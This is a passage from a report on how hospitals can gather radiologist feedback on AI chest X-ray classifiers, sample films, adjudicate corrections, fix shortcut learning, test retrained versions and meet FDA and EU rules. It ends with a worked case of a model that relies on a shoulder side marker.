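Targeted samples are better than random ones for finding faults that occur mostly in one group of patients. Suppose that 10% of films come from a ward with its own portable machine, and that a fault affects 20% of those films and no others. The fault affects only 2% of films overall, but 14 random films from that ward are enough for a 95% chance of including one. A hospital can draw a small sample for each machine, patient age group and beam direction, and add films on which the radiologist and the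 label disagreed. It should keep these targeted films separate from the random sample when it calculates error rates.

The form of the feedback limits how many films a hospital can afford. At the median of 5.3 minutes per trace in CheXthought, 1,000 spoken rationales would take

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 5.3}{60}\approx 88\ \text{hours},$$

or 11 working days of eight hours. At the collection's mean of 6.9 minutes, the total would be 115 hours. By contrast, the 30-second form would take about 75 minutes for 149 films, plus the time to read them. It makes sense to use the form on the whole sample and request a spoken rationale only where the form leaves the developer unsure what went wrong.

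### Planted wrong explanations

The figure of 149 depends on how often reviewers recognise a fault, which a hospital can measure by planting faults. It can show a heatmap from another patient, flip a heatmap from left to right, or change "left" to "right" in a written rationale. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, her detection rate is 80%, and finding a fault present in 2% of films would take 186 random films instead of 149. Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate, so the true rate could be as low as 56%, which would raise the number to about 265.

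Planting flawed explanations to test reviewers' attention seems to be untried in hospital feedback systems. The PET-CT study comes closest, but it altered a recommendation instead of an explanation, and only once per participant. A flipped heatmap is easier to notice than the errors that matter most, so some planted explanations should pair a wrong label with a true and relevant description, such as one of a real haze that a later CT scan showed to be harmless. Reviewers also need to see some explanations that are known to be sound, because someone who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

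Deliberately false explanations belong in review sessions on old films, where nobody is making a decision about a patient. Reviewers should be told beforehand that some explanations are false, and afterwards which ones. The software must also permanently label them as false, or a developer may later train a model on them.

### Second readers and adjudication

One specialist's objection may reflect her personal standards. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, two radiologists accepted 68% and 66% of an AI's suggestions, and a third accepted 41%. A developer who heard only from the third would think much less of the system. Specialists also disagree on the diagnosis itself for some findings. In CheXthought, a second reader confirmed pneumonia less than a third of the time.

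A second reader helps most when she gives her answer without seeing the first. In the earlier calculation for a concept model, where the model was right on 85% of films and the radiologist on 95%, about 23% of her edits replaced a correct finding with a wrong one. Suppose that the developer accepts an edit only if a second radiologist, also right 95% of the time, independently makes the same one. The accepted edits are then correct on

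$$0.15\times 0.95\times 0.95\approx 13.5\%$$

of films and wrong on $0.85\times 0.05\times 0.05\approx 0.2\%$, so only about 1.5% of accepted edits are wrong. In practice the gain will be smaller, because two radiologists who look at the same ambiguous haze tend to make the same mistake.

When two readers disagree, a third can decide, preferably with evidence the others lacked, such as a CT scan or the course of the illness. If the disagreement remains unresolved, the developer should record the film as uncertain and keep both answers, because a majority vote would turn real doubt into a firm training label. Drawings need another rule, since users of the hip fracture interface described by Geerdink and colleagues marked regions of very different sizes. Adjudicators could first agree on the location and then redraw the region to a common standard, using a few example drawings as a guide.

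A correction that will change the model for everyone needs a second reader's approval. A second reading of every comment would be wasteful, because some comments affect only one patient, such as when a radiologist dismisses a heatmap.

### Choosing a remedy

Before changing anything, the developer has to reproduce the problem, for instance by covering the marked region on a batch of films. The remedy depends on the result:

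| What the developer finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Covering the marked region hardly changes the output, but covering other regions does | Replace or withdraw the explanation and keep the classifier |
| Similar training films have wrong labels | Correct the labels and retrain |
| The output depends on something unrelated to the disease, such as a letter or the exposure | Add films in which it does not go with the disease, and retrain |
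| The model uses a real sign that the reviewer did not know | Keep the model and describe the sign to its users |
| The errors endanger patients and no repair is ready | Withdraw the classifier or return to an earlier version |

This scheme puts new data ahead of marked regions because balanced data improved accuracy more than heatmap penalties did in the retraining experiments. Withdrawing an explanation is the easiest remedy and probably the one developers neglect most. If a heatmap repeatedly highlights areas that do not affect the output, removing it takes no accurate information away from doctors.

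False alerts may need fixing even when each one is harmless. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a third of 65 radiologists agreed that the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. A feedback system that adds a form to every false alert will increase that time.

### Testing before release

Retraining can fix one fault and introduce another, as the extra false alarms in Oslo suggest. The developer should decide beforehand which results must improve and which must not get worse, and then run the old and new versions on the same films. At least some of the films should come from a hospital that supplied neither training films nor feedback. In the 2026 survey, 78% of participants considered testing at other sites crucial, and 74% said the same of testing on new patients as they arrive.

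Films from another hospital are useful for testing only if they can reveal the fault. The Frankfurt team's outside test was poorly suited to this because it had only Covid-19 cases. A test set should contain films with the suspected shortcut but no disease, and films with the disease but no shortcut. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) also recommends that each hospital maintain its own test set. Films from that set should never be used in feedback sessions, or they will gradually become training data.

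A new version can then run silently, processing incoming films without showing doctors the results. Kadoury and colleagues require this before any model reaches doctors. They also send ten benchmark examinations with each model, because different versions of the same programming library had processed images differently and changed the predictions. Without such a check, a hospital might blame the retraining for an installation error.

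### What the rules require

When a radiologist overrules a label, the device changes only if the manufacturer retrains the classifier on her correction. In the United States, a significant change can require a new submission to the FDA. To avoid a submission for every update, the manufacturer can file a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) lists procedures for retraining, evaluation and updates among the plan's parts. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk,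 2025) notes that other changes may still need one. The FDA guidance was issued in August 2025, replacing a December 2024 version, and appears to be still current in December 2026. It consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer may choose to submit each change separately.

The manufacturer has to plan the process for specialist feedback before it knows what the specialists will say. A plan might allow retraining on corrections that two radiologists have confirmed, for the same findings and type of film, if the new version passes a stated test at other hospitals. It would probably not cover a new diagnosis that radiologists asked for later.

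The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and, as Baskerville and colleagues summarise it, gives users the right to disregard, override or reverse the output. That right protects the radiologist's decision about her patient, but it does not oblige the manufacturer to retrain the model on that decision. It also does not guarantee good oversight, since a doctor persuaded by a plausible explanation will see no reason to override the output.

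These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 August 2028 as the new starting date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The Act's treatment of these devices may change again. Before the amendment's final adoption, Taylor Wessing reported in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that they would stay in the high-risk class, but that the Commission had proposed making the medical device rules their main framework. Those rules already require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, so a European manufacturer cannot put off collecting error reports until 2028.

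### The shoulder heatmap from objection to release

In the constructed case, the senior radiologist opens the X-ray of the 70-year-old man, which the hospital drew for its random sample. She records possible pneumonia because of the haze at the lung base. The software stores her answer and shows the label, which she accepts. Then it shows the heatmap. She marks the explanation as false, chooses "wrong place", enters "side marker, right shoulder" and clicks on the lung base to show where the heat should be. She says the heatmap did not change her reading and continues to treat the case as possible pneumonia.

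The CT scan the next day shows clear lungs, and the hospital's system adds this result to the record. The scan shows that the label and her click on the lung base were both wrong, but her objection to the shoulder still holds. A second radiologist, who sees the film and the heatmap but not her answers, also objects to the shoulder. He too suspects pneumonia, so agreement between the two would not have been enough to establish the correct label.

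The developer covers the letter R on the man's film, and the pneumonia score falls from 0.91 to 0.35. On 200 other films with the letter, covering it lowers the score by 0.30 on average, while covering an equally large patch on the opposite shoulder lowers it by 0.02. The heatmap therefore correctly showed that the model relied on the letter, and withdrawing the heatmap would have hidden this fault. If the score had hardly moved in either test, the developer would have looked for a fault in the heatmap instead.

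The training records show that most of the pneumonia films came from one hospital, where radiographers use metal letters. The developer adds films that show a letter and clear lungs, and films that show pneumonia but no letter. The developer also adds the man's film, labeled "no pneumonia", but leaves out the click on the lung base. Meanwhile, the hospital tells its doctors not to rely on the pneumonia label for films with a metal letter.

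The retrained version is tested on films from another hospital, which include pneumonia and clear lungs, each with and without a letter. It has to find at least as many pneumonias as the old version, raise no more false alarms, and give nearly the same score whether or not the letter is covered. It then runs silently for a month at the radiologist's own hospital. If the manufacturer's plan with the FDA covers this kind of retraining and the version has passed the plan's tests, American hospitals can receive it without a new submission.

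One radiologist whom Chow and colleagues interviewed had learned that doctors stop giving feedback if they don't hear what came of it. So the developer writes to the senior radiologist to explain that the letter R had raised the score and that the haze she reported was only soft tissue.
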